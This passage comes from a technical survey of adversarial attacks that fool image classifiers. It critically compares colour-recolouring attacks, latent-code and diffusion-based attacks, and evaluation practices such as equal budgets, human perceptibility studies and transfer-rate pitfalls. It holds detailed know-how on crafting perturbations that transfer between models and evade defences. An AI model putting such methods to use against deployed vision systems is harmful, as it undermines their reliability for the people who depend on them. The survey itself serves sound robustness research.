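The search method matters more here than for procedural noise. In both papers, gradient descent clearly beat random search, even when random search had many more tries. Adding pieces to the curve helped gradient descent but hurt random search, because most random curves with many pieces are useless.

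In the first paper, ACE seemed to transfer much better than the gradient-sign attacks. With Inception v3 as the source, it fooled ResNet-50 on 16.4% of images, compared with 5.4% for FGSM and 5.0% for BIM. But Zhao and colleagues limited both baselines to changes of 2 levels per pixel, while ACE's largest changes were around 46 levels.

The second paper gave I-FGSM a budget of 16 levels. The table shows success rates in per cent. ColorFool, from Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), randomly recolours regions of the image within ranges chosen to keep the colours looking natural.

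| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0 | 56.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| ColorFool | 60.2 | 69.6 | 41.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AdvCF | 88.7 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 30.3 |

The transfer figures are similar because Zhao and colleagues tuned the other gradient-based attacks to match AdvCF and then compared how the images looked. The table therefore doesn't show which attack transfers best. When allowed to make very large changes, AdvCF transfers about as well as I-FGSM at 16 levels, except on AlexNet, an old network that colour changes fool easily. I-FGSM is a weak baseline for transfer, and Wang and colleagues complain of unfair comparisons in this field.

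AdvCF's colour changes survive some defences better than I-FGSM's perturbations. JPEG compression and median filtering undid many I-FGSM examples but fewer of the colour attacks, which have little fine noise to remove. Converting images to greyscale undid more of the colour attacks than of the I-FGSM examples.

Adversarial training on either I-FGSM or AdvCF gave little protection against the other. A CIFAR-10 model trained on I-FGSM examples kept 49.6% accuracy against I-FGSM but only 16.5% against AdvCF. Training on AdvCF gave 54.0% accuracy against AdvCF but only 5.5% against I-FGSM. Surprisingly, the I-FGSM model resisted ReColorAdv better than the AdvCF model did, with 20.1% accuracy against 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ReColorAdv's more localised changes. Their explanation fits the suspicion that ReColorAdv's fine grid makes it behave partly like a pixel attack on small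 images.

### Natural Color Fool

ReColorAdv and AdvCF keep recolouring under control by limiting the function. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, allow much larger changes but take the new colours from real photographs. (They are not the team behind *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*.) Their library holds 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. For each image, the attack does the following:

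1. A segmentation model labels the regions of the image, such as sky or car.
2. The attack picks a random distribution from the library for each label and mixes them in proportion to area. This gives a target mean colour $\mu_H$ and a target covariance $\Sigma_H$, which describes how the colours spread.
3. It calculates a 3-by-3 matrix $T$ that gives the image this spread, and recolours every pixel in CIELab, a relative of CIELUV:

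$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T \Sigma_x T^\top = \Sigma_H .$$

4. It repeats this for 50 random targets and keeps the one that raises the source model's loss most.
5. It adjusts the nine entries of $T$ with 15 momentum sign steps, moving none by more than 0.2.
6. It runs the whole procedure ten times and returns the best result.

With a single channel, $T$ is the target standard deviation divided by the original one. If the original values have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the target values have mean 60 and standard deviation 15, then $T$ is 1.5 and a value of 70 becomes 1.5 × (70 − 50) + 60 = 90.

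The segmentation affects only the target. One matrix recolours the whole image, so the sky can end up with colours that the library supplied for cars. The mapping is linear in the matrix entries and, after shifting by the mean, in the colours. The only non-linear part is the conversion between CIELab and RGB.

The next table shows success rates in per cent for examples built on ResNet-18. The mean covers eight target models, three of them vision transformers. The random attack, published by Hosseini and Poovendran in 2018, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image.

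| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Random hue and saturation | 46.9 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 37.7 |
| ReColorAdv | 39.9 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| ACE | 26.0 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 21.5 |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 57.0 |

Yuan and colleagues report the error on unaltered images, which many transfer papers leave out. Adjusting for that error, Natural Color Fool fooled VGG-19 on at least 68% of the images the model had classified correctly. But the rival attacks ran at their default settings, at which ReColorAdv and ACE make smaller changes than Natural Color Fool. The random attack beat ACE on all eight targets, so the size of the change probably explains much of the ranking.

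Changing an image's colours to other realistic ones increases error even without any search. With Inception v3 as the source model, the mean error on eight other models was 11.1% for unaltered images and 26.4% for images with random colours from the library. Keeping the best of 50 random targets raised it to 34.3%, and the full procedure raised it to 46.8%. The search therefore accounts for over half of the total increase.

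JPEG compression and ComDefend, a defence based on a compression network, made classification worse even on unaltered images, although the paper also reports that some defences make the attack stronger. JPEG compression raised the attack's success rate on VGG-19 from 57.7% to 62.6%, but it also raised the model's error on unaltered images from 11.4% to 17.4%. ComDefend added 15.8 percentage points to the attack's success rate and 16.8 to the error on unaltered images.

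The main experiments on Natural Color Fool include no gradient-sign attack on pixels. *NatADiff* (2025), which introduces a diffusion-based attack, compared the method with PGD and AutoAttack and found that those two transferred worst. Natural Color Fool transferred better than they did but worse than the diffusion-based attack, and the paper attributes this second result to the method being confined to the colours of an existing image. It is unclear how Natural Color Fool compares with gradient attacks designed for transfer.

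### RetouchUAA

Xie, He and Fang (2023), in *RetouchUAA*, imitate a photographer who makes a series of edits to different parts of an image. The attack first undoes the non-linear encoding of brightness in ordinary image files, as professional retouching does. It then finds the image's five main colours and makes a soft mask for each, which gives a pixel more weight the closer its colour is to that main colour. If $R_k$ is the sequence of edits for mask $\Omega_k$, each stage computes

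$$x_{k+1} = R_k(x_k) \odot \Omega_k + x_k \odot (1 - \Omega_k),$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The masks depend on colour and not on position. As long as the edits themselves treat each pixel separately, as changes of hue and white balance do, pixels of equal colour still stay equal.

Each mask gets up to 30 edits, and the attacker learns both the strength of each edit and a table of probabilities for choosing its type. A discrete choice has no gradient, so the attack uses Gumbel-Softmax, which samples randomly but lets gradients pass through to the probabilities. A separate network, trained on professionally retouched photographs, estimates how far an image is from a standard style, and the attack penalises this distance. Once an image fools the source model, the search continues for 30 more steps and returns the image with the best style score.

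Xie and colleagues compared how well the attacks transferred between models, after adjusting the other attacks to match RetouchUAA on an automatic score of image quality. The table shows each attack's success rate, in per cent, averaged over the six ordered pairs of Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet V3.

| Attack | Competition images (objects) | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 19.5 | 53.5 |
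| MI-FGSM | 20.2 | 56.0 |
| AdvCF | 19.3 | 62.0 |
| ColorFool | 21.4 | 61.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 23.1 | 72.5 |
| RetouchUAA | 26.6 | 75.2 |

RetouchUAA leads on both averages, but ReColorAdv beats it on four of the twelve individual pairs. AdvCF does no better than PGD on objects. MI-FGSM only narrowly beats PGD, which is odd because momentum usually improves transfer a great deal. MI-FGSM probably had to use a small budget to match the quality score, because the score penalises noise.

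Ordinary errors also seem to inflate these figures. PGD examples fooled MobileNet V3 on 35.2% of images whether they were generated on Inception v3 or DenseNet-121, so this looks like MobileNet V3's own error rate.

Without the extra 30 steps, RetouchUAA's transfer rate from Inception v3 to DenseNet-121 fell from 22.9% to 16.3%, below PGD's 18.5%. Pushing further past the source model's decision boundary improves transfer whatever function the attacker uses, as raising κ does in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

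### Do people notice, and do they still see the same thing?

People can see a large change of colour, which is an objection to all these attacks. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues concede that unrestricted changes may be noticeable. Zhao and colleagues reply that viewers rarely have the original for comparison, so an adversarial image only has to avoid suspicion. People are also used to filtered photographs. A popular Instagram filter lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2%, and an AdvCF attack steered towards the same style lowered it to 8.7%.

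Their user study is the best human evidence on these attacks. Workers saw an original above two adversarial versions and chose the one they would find more acceptable to share on social media. The study used 222 images and judgements from 262 workers. Workers preferred AdvCF to ColorFool in 60.1% of comparisons, but preferred it to ReColorAdv in only 32.9%. They preferred it in only 32.0% of comparisons with cAdv, an attack by Bhattad and colleagues that steers an automatic colouring network. Because workers had to choose between two altered images, the results show which attacks they preferred but not whether any of the images would pass as normal. The study also didn't include a pixel attack.

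Yuan and colleagues relied on NIMA, a network that rates the quality of photographs, and found that Natural Color Fool lowered the images' technical score only from 5.03 to 4.94. The random hue attack scored 4.92 even though its results include green skies and purple grass, so implausible colours seem to have little effect on this score. Among the attacks tested, NIMA's aesthetic score was highest for ColorFool and lowest for ReColorAdv, whereas the workers preferred ReColorAdv to ColorFool in 69.7% of comparisons. The two studies used different images and settings, but these differences are unlikely to explain the reversal.

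The score used by Xie and colleagues matches human judgement more closely, ranking ReColorAdv above ColorFool in five of six tests. But they noticed that ReColorAdv can break smooth shading into visible bands, which the score apparently doesn't capture.

A more serious objection is that new colours may change what the image shows. Colour helps to distinguish some objects, so if an attack turns a lemon orange and the classifier labels it "orange", a person might well agree. The image would then not be an adversarial example. Quality scores can't detect this, and neither can asking people to choose between two altered images. Researchers would have to show people the altered image alone and ask them to name the object.

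## Generative models: perturbing a latent code

A colour curve or a warp can only make the kinds of change its designer chose. An attacker can instead use a generative model, a network that has learned from a large collection of photographs how images vary. The model's decoder turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and the attacker searches for a code whose image fools the classifier. Some of these attacks transfer well, especially to vision transformers, but they often change pixels by more than the usual limit.

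### Sending the gradient through a decoder

The simplest source of latent codes is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a code $z_0$, and the decoder uses the code to rebuild an approximation of $x$. The autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion compresses the 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256 image into 4,096 numbers.

The attacker starts from the code $z_0$. At each step, the attacker decodes the current code $z$ into an image and computes the gradient of the source classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, as in FGSM. Backpropagating through the decoder multiplies this gradient by $J^\top$, as in other reparameterised attacks, and gives the gradient with respect to $z$. The attacker then adjusts $z$ to raise the loss.

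Suppose raising one number in the code by 0.1 brightens one pixel by 3 levels and darkens another by 2. Each level of brightening adds 0.01 to the loss for the first pixel and 0.02 for the second. FGSM would brighten both pixels. Raising the number in the code changes the loss by 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.02 = −0.01, so the attacker has to lower it, which brightens the second pixel and darkens the first.

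The decoder learned its patterns of change from photographs, so they are mostly smooth, unlike FGSM's speckle.

### Training a network once

An attacker can also train a network to produce adversarial examples, so that the parameters are the network's weights and all images share them. Baluja and Fischer introduced this approach in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017). In its simplest form, they trained a network $g$ to minimise

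$$\beta\,\lVert g(x)-x\rVert^2 + \lVert f(g(x)) - r\rVert^2,$$

where $f(g(x))$ is the classifier's output and $r$ is its original output, edited to put a chosen wrong class on top. The first term keeps the image close to the original. Training is slow, but the finished network alters a new image in a single pass, without any gradients.

Networks of this kind are still among the best transfer attacks. One of them, LTP, learns to push the source model's internal features for the altered image away from those for the original. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, LTP averaged 75.1% across thirteen models and defences, nearly twice MI-FGSM's 38.3%. DiffAttack, which optimises a latent code separately for each image, averaged 48.2%.

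### Latent Transfer Attack

The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA), from March 2026, also optimises a code for each image. It uses Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder but no other part of the generator. The attacker minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L\big(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z))\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; |\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon\big).$$

The first term is the source model's loss averaged over random transformations $t$ of the decoded image. At each step the attacker draws four transformations, each of which resizes the image to between 224 and 288 pixels and crops it near the centre. The decoder's images are 256 pixels wide but classifiers usually take 224, so an attack tuned to one exact resizing might fail under another. The second term penalises changes larger than ε = 16/255, with λ = 10.

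The attacker runs the search for 150 steps with Adam. The attacker doesn't limit the size of the change to the code, $z - z_0$, but blurs this change with a small Gaussian kernel every ten steps. Each blur leaves a uniform change as it is and reduces a checkerboard pattern to about a third of its strength. The last blur comes after the last step, so no later step can undo it.

The next table shows what each part contributes when the source model is ResNet-50. Success is the mean over nine models, including the source. The typical change is the root-mean-square change implied by the mean PSNR.

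| Version | Mean success (%) | Typical change (levels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2 | 12.8 | 0.118 |
| Search on the code | 96.8 | 25.9 | 0.369 |
| Search and penalty | 96.5 | 24.8 | 0.363 |
| Search and transformations | 98.1 | 27.6 | 0.387 |
| Search and blur | 82.0 | 18.1 | 0.204 |
| Search, transformations and blur | 90.3 | 20.1 | 0.237 |
| Full attack | 89.9 | 19.7 | 0.235 |

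The search reaches 96.8% success without the transformations, although the paper calls them the main driver of transfer. They add only 1.3 points to the plain search and about 8 to the blurred one. The blur lowers success by up to 15 points but makes the change smaller and less visible. Success rises almost exactly in step with the size of the change, so the ablation doesn't show that any component improves transfer at a fixed size.

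### Transfer by source and target

LTA's strongest rivals were BFA and P2FA, two pixel attacks that disrupt the source model's internal features. The table gives mean success rates in per cent, each averaged over four targets, excluding the source model.

| Source | Targets | BFA | P2FA | DiffAttack | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 91.6 | 94.5 | 50.0 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Transformers | 72.8 | 68.1 | 41.9 | 86.5 |
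| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 93.3 | 98.0 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Transformers | 82.5 | 80.9 | 53.6 | 91.7 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 90.8 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 99.3 |
| VGG-16 | Transformers | 61.7 | 46.0 | 54.5 | 97.2 |

With either ResNet as the source, LTA leads only on transformers, and both pixel attacks beat it on other convolutional networks. With VGG-16 as the source, LTA leads on every target by a wide margin. *Latent Transfer Attack* suggests that VGG-16 has simpler, more generic features. However, LTA also makes by far its largest changes when VGG-16 is the source.

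These comparisons omit LTP, which would have been hard to beat. On the seven target models that also appear in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, LTP's mean success rate was 87.5% in that benchmark, and LTA's from ResNet-50 was 87.6% here. The conditions seem comparable because BFA's mean is almost the same in both papers, provided that LTP's generator used the benchmark's default source, ResNet-50. LTP did better on convolutional networks, and LTA on two of the transformers.

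LTA took 38 seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor. BFA took about 2 seconds, P2FA 23 and DiffAttack 68, while GI-FGSM, a momentum attack, took half a second. A trained generator like LTP would need only one pass.

### Does the lead survive an equal budget?

LTA's images exceed its stated budget of 16 levels. FGSM uses the whole budget and has a PSNR of 24.05, the lowest possible within that budget. LTA's mean PSNR was 22.26 from ResNet-50, 21.99 from ResNet-152 and 18.75 from VGG-16. These values correspond to typical changes of about 20, 20 and 29 levels, compared with about 12 for BFA and P2FA.

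The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. If every value exceeded the budget by another 16 levels, this would add 10 × 16/255, or 0.63, to the penalty. Halving the probability of the true class raises the usual loss by 0.69, so a single halving would outweigh that violation. This probably explains why mean success stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% when ε changed from 4 to 32 levels.

*Latent Transfer Attack* justifies the soft penalty by arguing that clipping the image and encoding it again would disturb the latent code. This is a fair objection to clipping during the search, but the attacker could still clip the final image, which doesn't need to be encoded again. Testing those clipped images would show how much of the transfer remains when the perturbation is limited to 16 levels.

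Part of the change comes from the decoder rather than the attack, since encoding and decoding an image without any search typically changes it by 12.8 levels. If this error is unrelated to the adversarial part, the adversarial part is about 15 levels for ResNet-50 and 26 for VGG-16, still more than the pixel attacks used. An attacker could avoid most of the decoder's error by adding $\mathrm{Dec}(z) - \mathrm{Dec}(z_0)$ to the original image, which cancels the error at the start of the search.

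LTA compares better on measures of visual similarity. With attacks crafted on ResNet-50, its LPIPS was 0.235, close to P2FA's 0.232 and better than BFA's 0.271, and its success rate against transformers was 18 percentage points higher than P2FA's. With attacks crafted on VGG-16, its LPIPS of 0.320 was worse than either rival's, so its huge lead in success rate there came with more visible changes to the images.

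In a small study, eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They called 91.5% of clean images original, compared with 57.0% of those from DiffAttack, 19.2% from GI-FGSM, 19.0% from LTA and 11.5% from P2FA. LTA was therefore about as conspicuous as a pixel attack at 16 levels. Its advantage on transformers seems to hold at similar visibility when the source is a ResNet, but nobody has shown that it holds at an equal pixel budget.

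### IDATA and invertible diffusion

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it gradually over many steps. Stable Diffusion does this on latent codes and decodes only the final one. DiffAttack adds noise to the original image's code in a way that the model can approximately reverse, changes the noisy code, and uses the model to denoise and decode it. The attacker has to send the gradient back through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores each step's intermediate results, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

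*IDATA*, from August 2026, avoids this by making each step exactly reversible. It keeps two copies of the code, $a$ and $b$, and updates one at a time:

$$a' = \alpha a + \beta\, n(b), \qquad b' = \alpha b + \beta\, n(a').$$

Here $n$ is the network that predicts noise, and α and β are fixed numbers for each step. Given $a'$ and $b'$, the attacker can calculate $n(a')$, subtract its contribution to recover $b$, and then recover $a$ in the same way. The network itself doesn't have to be invertible. A mixing step then keeps the copies from drifting apart:

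$$a'' = p\,a' + (1-p)\,b', \qquad b'' = p\,b' + (1-p)\,a''.$$

With $p = 0.93$, values of 10 and 20 become 10.7 and 19.349. To recover the original values, the attacker first computes (19.349 − 0.07 × 10.7)/0.93 = 20, then (10.7 − 0.07 × 20)/0.93 = 10. The attacker can therefore discard the intermediate codes and recompute them during backpropagation.

IDATA also changes only the low frequencies of the code. It splits the noisy code with a wavelet transform and adds a learned perturbation to the coarse part, so the four values in each 2-by-2 block of the code shift by the same amount. The attacker learns the perturbation in 20 sign-gradient steps with momentum, raising the source model's loss for both copies while penalising LPIPS.

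Invertibility cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes but hardly changed transfer (67.1% to 67.3%). The paper's LPIPS limit of 0.14, rather than memory, limited the attack's depth. The standard version perturbs the code 20 denoising steps before the end because starting at 24 steps exceeded that limit. The low-frequency restriction reduced LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138 but also reduced transfer from 67.3% to 65.0%. The paper credits the restriction with better transfer, but this ablation supports only the gain in similarity.

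### How much IDATA improves transfer

The table shows the mean success rate in per cent over ten targets, excluding the source. PI-FGSM is a pixel attack, and ACA is an earlier diffusion attack that optimises the latent code with fewer restrictions on how the image may change.

| Source | PI-FGSM | ACA | DiffAttack | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.7 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | 32.6 | 36.7 | 34.6 | 37.6 |
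| Swin-B (transformer) | 55.1 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| Mixer-B (neither type) | 25.4 | 55.2 | 53.1 | 56.6 |

*IDATA* beats DiffAttack by 2 to 4 points with slightly lower LPIPS. It beats ACA by only about 1 to 2 points, but ACA's LPIPS is nearly three times as high. Transfer still depends on the architecture. IDATA attacks crafted on ResNet-50 fooled other convolutional networks 73% of the time and transformers 55%, while those crafted on Swin-B fooled convolutional networks 63% of the time and transformers 66%.

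These leads are much smaller than the differences between papers' results for the same attack. DiffAttack images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2 77.1% of the time in IDATA's tests, but 51.5% in LTA's and 51.3% in Wang and colleagues'. Different model weights or attack settings could explain the gap. LTA's 89.9% and IDATA's 62.7% therefore don't show which attack transfers better.

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested earlier attacks on the same eleven models, using all the other models in turn as sources. DiffAttack left the targets with 39.4% accuracy and ACA with 38.6%. S²I-FGSM, a pixel attack from 2022 that randomly varies the image's frequencies, left them with 41.9%, so the diffusion attacks transferred only slightly better. Their FID scores were also better, at about 65 compared with 77.

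Stronger diffusion attacks tend to lose some of that image quality. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports that the best version of its attack, APA-GC, had a black-box success rate 24.4 points higher than ACA's. In tests by Chen and colleagues, APA-GC reduced classifier accuracy to 17.7%, but its FID was 72.0, the worst of the diffusion attacks.

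An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on transfer. Chen and colleagues' own attack estimates a gradient from the target's output probabilities during the last five denoising steps and uses it to update the code. With up to 720 queries per image, the attack reduced accuracy to 12.1% with an FID of 59.6, close to the 57.8 of unaltered images. It beat APA-GC on both measures, but it needs access to the target's outputs, which a pure transfer attack does not.

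### Defended targets

Both new attacks do well against defences. LTA examples built on ResNet-50 fooled a classifier protected by DiffPure 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack and 26.9% for BFA. DiffPure cleans the input with a diffusion model, which probably erases fine speckle more easily than broad changes in shading. But LTA's changes were also much larger than BFA's, and larger changes are harder to erase.

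*IDATA* used Mixer-B as the source and four adversarially trained Inception-type networks as targets. Its attack fooled the targets 62.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for ACA, 47.5% for DiffAttack and 21.0% for PI-FGSM. According to Chen and colleagues, these networks misclassify 16.8% of unaltered images, so PI-FGSM had little effect. The networks were trained years ago to resist pixel perturbations, so the result is only weak evidence about newer defences.

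IDATA's changes survive purification. Its success fell by only 6.8 points under DiffPure, compared with 13.9 for DiffAttack and 52.4 for DI-FGSM, a pixel attack. These drops were measured on Mixer-B, the model whose gradients the attacker had used, so they don't measure transfer, which is how often the cleaned images would fool a different model.

### Errors caused by the decoder alone

A decoder never reproduces an image perfectly, so a classifier might fail on the reconstruction even if the attacker changes nothing. In LTA's ablation, encoding and decoding without a search gave a "success" rate of 10.2%, which includes any images that the models would have misclassified anyway. The decoder can therefore explain only a small part of LTA's 89.9% success rate on undefended models. There is no such control for the defended models, where reconstruction might cause more errors.

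*IDATA* reports an average error of 10.6% on unaltered images, and as much as 23.5% on one model, but gives no result for images that pass through its diffusion process unperturbed. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reconstruction causes only modest error. When they denoised images with a push towards a competing class but made no adversarial change to the code, ResNet-50 kept 85.2% accuracy and a vision transformer kept 88.8%, compared with 92.7% and 93.7% on unaltered images in IDATA. Reconstruction and the push together therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 to 8 points. IDATA starts from a noisier code, which could make its reconstruction errors larger, although its exact reversal should make them smaller.

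### Does the image keep its label?

Like colour attacks, attacks that use generative models can change what an image shows. Chen and colleagues found that ACA sometimes redraws the scene, in one case adding a second aircraft. One version of their own attack steers denoising towards the class that the target classifier ranks second. This steering cut accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1% but raised FID from 59.6 to 67.4. They acknowledge that strong steering can introduce features of that second class, so a person might also label some of the additional successful images differently.

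Early work on generated adversarial examples checked for this problem by having people label the images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) counted an image as a success only if people gave it the intended label, because a generator could otherwise draw the target class. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), all five annotators agreed on a label for only about half of the images, though the share varied by dataset. These images had no original to stay close to, which makes ambiguity more likely.

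Images can keep their true labels when the changes are controlled. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 4,800 images of scenes and objects, and their majority vote matched the true label 99.2% of the time. Most mismatches came from coarse changes of style, which made some images unrecognisable.

Many later papers dropped this check. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) had 60 people label 200 images, showing them each altered image before its original and letting them answer "Other / I don't know". It points out that none of the unrestricted attacks it used as baselines came with such a study.

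LTA's eight participants judged whether images had been modified but did not identify what the images showed, and IDATA's evidence on image quality comes from LPIPS, FID and a few example images. Neither attack is especially likely to replace one object with another, because LTA uses no text prompt or target class and IDATA gives the diffusion model the name of the true class while denoising. But LTA's changes concentrate on the main object, and those generated from VGG-16 are large enough that it would be worth asking people to name the object.

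The evidence suggests that people can generally notice the changes diffusion attacks make. In *SCOOTER*, 346 participants assessed three diffusion-based attacks and three colour attacks, and all six failed to produce imperceptible images.

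## How the attacks compare when success and transfer are measured fairly

The table describes one attack from each of the seven families. Parameter counts are for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, except LTA's, which is for 256 by 256.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Parameters | What limits the change | Access to the source model | Strongest evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
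| Carlini–Wagner | The input to a tanh for each pixel value | 150,528 | A penalty on distance (the tanh only keeps pixels valid) | Gradients | Near 100% between two MNIST models, with κ of 20 or more |
| AI-FGTM | The pixel values themselves | 150,528 | Clipping to ε | Gradients | 89.3% on six defended models, against 83.7% with the sign |
| HAAM | Coefficients of a smooth function | About 10 | Scaling to ±ε | Gradients | 43.4% on three networks, against 27.9% for BIM at similar SSIM |
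| Procedural noise | Settings of a noise formula | 4 | A function with a fixed range, multiplied by ε | Outputs, or none | One pattern raised the error of five models by 26 to 57 points |
| stAdv | Two displacements per pixel | 100,352 | A smoothness penalty | Gradients | 4.1% on ResNet-152, against 1.1% for BIM, but behind BIM on two other networks |
| ReColorAdv | Output colours on a grid | 49,152 | A limit on each colour's shift, and a smoothness penalty | Gradients | 72.5% on photographs of scenes, against 56.0% for MI-FGSM at a similar quality score |
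| LTA | A latent code | 4,096 | A weak penalty on changes above ε | Gradients | 86.5% on four transformers, against 72.8% for BFA, which made smaller changes |

The figures in the last column come from different images, target models and ways of counting, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Even on the same images, several choices in the test can change which attack performs best.

### Equal budgets and equal visibility

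An equal ε is a reasonable basis for comparing one pixel attack with another. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, ran twelve such attacks and found that perturbations built on the same source model had similar L2 norms. But across the seven families, the same ε can produce very different amounts of change. The typical change is 42% of ε for HAAM's simplest pattern and about 125% for LTA with ResNet-50 as the source model (20 levels at ε = 16). Matching the attacks on SSIM instead favours smooth patterns, as HAAM's results showed.

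Human judgement avoids the bias of any one formula, but it needs a suitable test. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) notes that few papers on unrestricted attacks include tests on people, and that none of those tests offers statistically significant results. Its successor, *SCOOTER*, uses equivalence bounds. An ordinary test looks for a difference in how people judge altered and unaltered images, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference falls within set bounds. If people call 90% of unaltered images real and the bounds are ±10 points, the researcher must show that the rate for altered images lies between 80% and 100%, after allowing for sampling error.

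The size of the budget also affects the ranking. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, found that most transfer attacks gain about equally as ε grows. Four of them (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) did very well at large budgets but lost more than the others at small ones. These four try to make the image look less like its true class to the model, which apparently takes a larger change than raising the loss. Results at one value of ε therefore can't show which attack is better in general. For attacks that change images in different ways, plotting transfer against the share of people who notice the change would be more informative.

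### What the transfer rate leaves out

Suppose two attacks each alter the same 1,000 images. Attack A fools the source model on 900 and attack B on 500. If A's transfer rate is 40% and B's is 60%, A fools both models on 360 images and B on 300. A fools both models more often despite its lower transfer rate, and B would need a transfer rate of 72% to match it.

B's higher rate might also come from easier images. Suppose A fools the source on all 500 images where B does, and on 400 harder ones. If 320 of A's attacks on the shared images transfer to the target, its transfer rate there is 64%, against 60% for B. If only 40 of its attacks on the harder images transfer, its overall rate falls to 40%. Comparing the attacks only on images where both fool the source would remove this effect.

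Yu and colleagues' results show a small reversal of this kind between MI-FGSM and IR, an attack designed to reduce interactions between perturbed pixels. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the transfer rate was 66.3% for IR and 62.0% for MI-FGSM. But IR fooled the source model on only 92.8% of images, while MI-FGSM fooled it on nearly all of them. As a share of all images, IR fooled both models on 61.6% and MI-FGSM on 61.9%.

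### Errors that the attack didn't cause

If a target gets a share $e$ of unaltered images wrong, and the attack corrects none of those errors, a success rate of $s$ over all images means that the attack fooled

$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

of the images that the target would have classified correctly. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, $e$ is probably about 39% for the adversarially trained model, judging by the weakest attacks. LTP, MEF and OPS score 41.1%, 47.6% and 60.9% on this model. After the correction they come to roughly 3%, 14% and 36%. What looked like a modest lead for OPS is a large one, and LTP, the best of the trained generators in that benchmark, has almost no effect on this model.

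Researchers can avoid the correction by using only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack. Yu and colleagues chose 5,000 images that all seven of their source models classified correctly, but they tested on 18 targets, so ordinary errors by the other eleven could still count as successes. A stricter filter would probably leave images that are easier than average to classify, so attacks would tend to look weaker.

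### Which models the attacker uses and attacks

Which of two attacks transfers better often depends on the target model. SGM and LinBP both change how gradients flow back through the source network. With ResNet-50 as the source, Yu and colleagues found that LinBP had a higher success rate than SGM on VGG-16 (91.5% to 85.4%) but a lower one on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (9.5% to 13.4%). Tests on convolutional networks alone would not have shown that SGM was the better attack on this transformer.

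Averages over target models can hide how few images fool all of them. DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, did best on this measure with ViT-B/16 as the source model. Its images fooled an average of 9.4 of the 18 models, but only 5.6% of them fooled all 18. For PGD images from ResNet-50, that share was 0.1%.

The source model can matter more than the design of the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from the benchmark's, used 500 images that all its classifiers got right. At ε = 16/255, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, PGD fooled three newer networks only 6.2% of the time on average, while the best specialised attack, OPS, reached 71.9%. Plain PGD did better than OPS when the source was an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer, fooling the same three networks 78.3% of the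 time.

They suspect that much of the success at this budget comes from damage to the image rather than from a weakness the models share. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget and mostly failed. The hardened source must have produced a more harmful pattern, though perhaps one that also hides the object from people. Asking people to name the objects would help to show whether it does. Either way, papers on reparameterised attacks could include PGD on a hardened source as an easy-to-run baseline.

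Their preferred test lowers ε to 4/255, which shrinks the differences between attacks. OPS's success rate falls to 14.3% and PGD's to 2.8%. BFA does slightly better than MEF at the larger budget (51.4% vs. 49.4%) but worse at the smaller one (6.9% vs. 8.6%). All these attacks still fooled the source model at least 96% of the time, so almost all of the drop comes from weaker transfer.

### Ten steps or several hundred

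More steps do not help every attack. Zheng and colleagues found that most methods level off after about 50 steps. MI-FGSM and several other momentum attacks did best at ten steps and got worse with more, apparently because accumulated old gradients misdirect the search. Shrinking the step size or, for one attack, resetting the momentum every few steps recovered at least most of the lost performance. A comparison at 50 steps with the usual step size would therefore be unfair to MI-FGSM.

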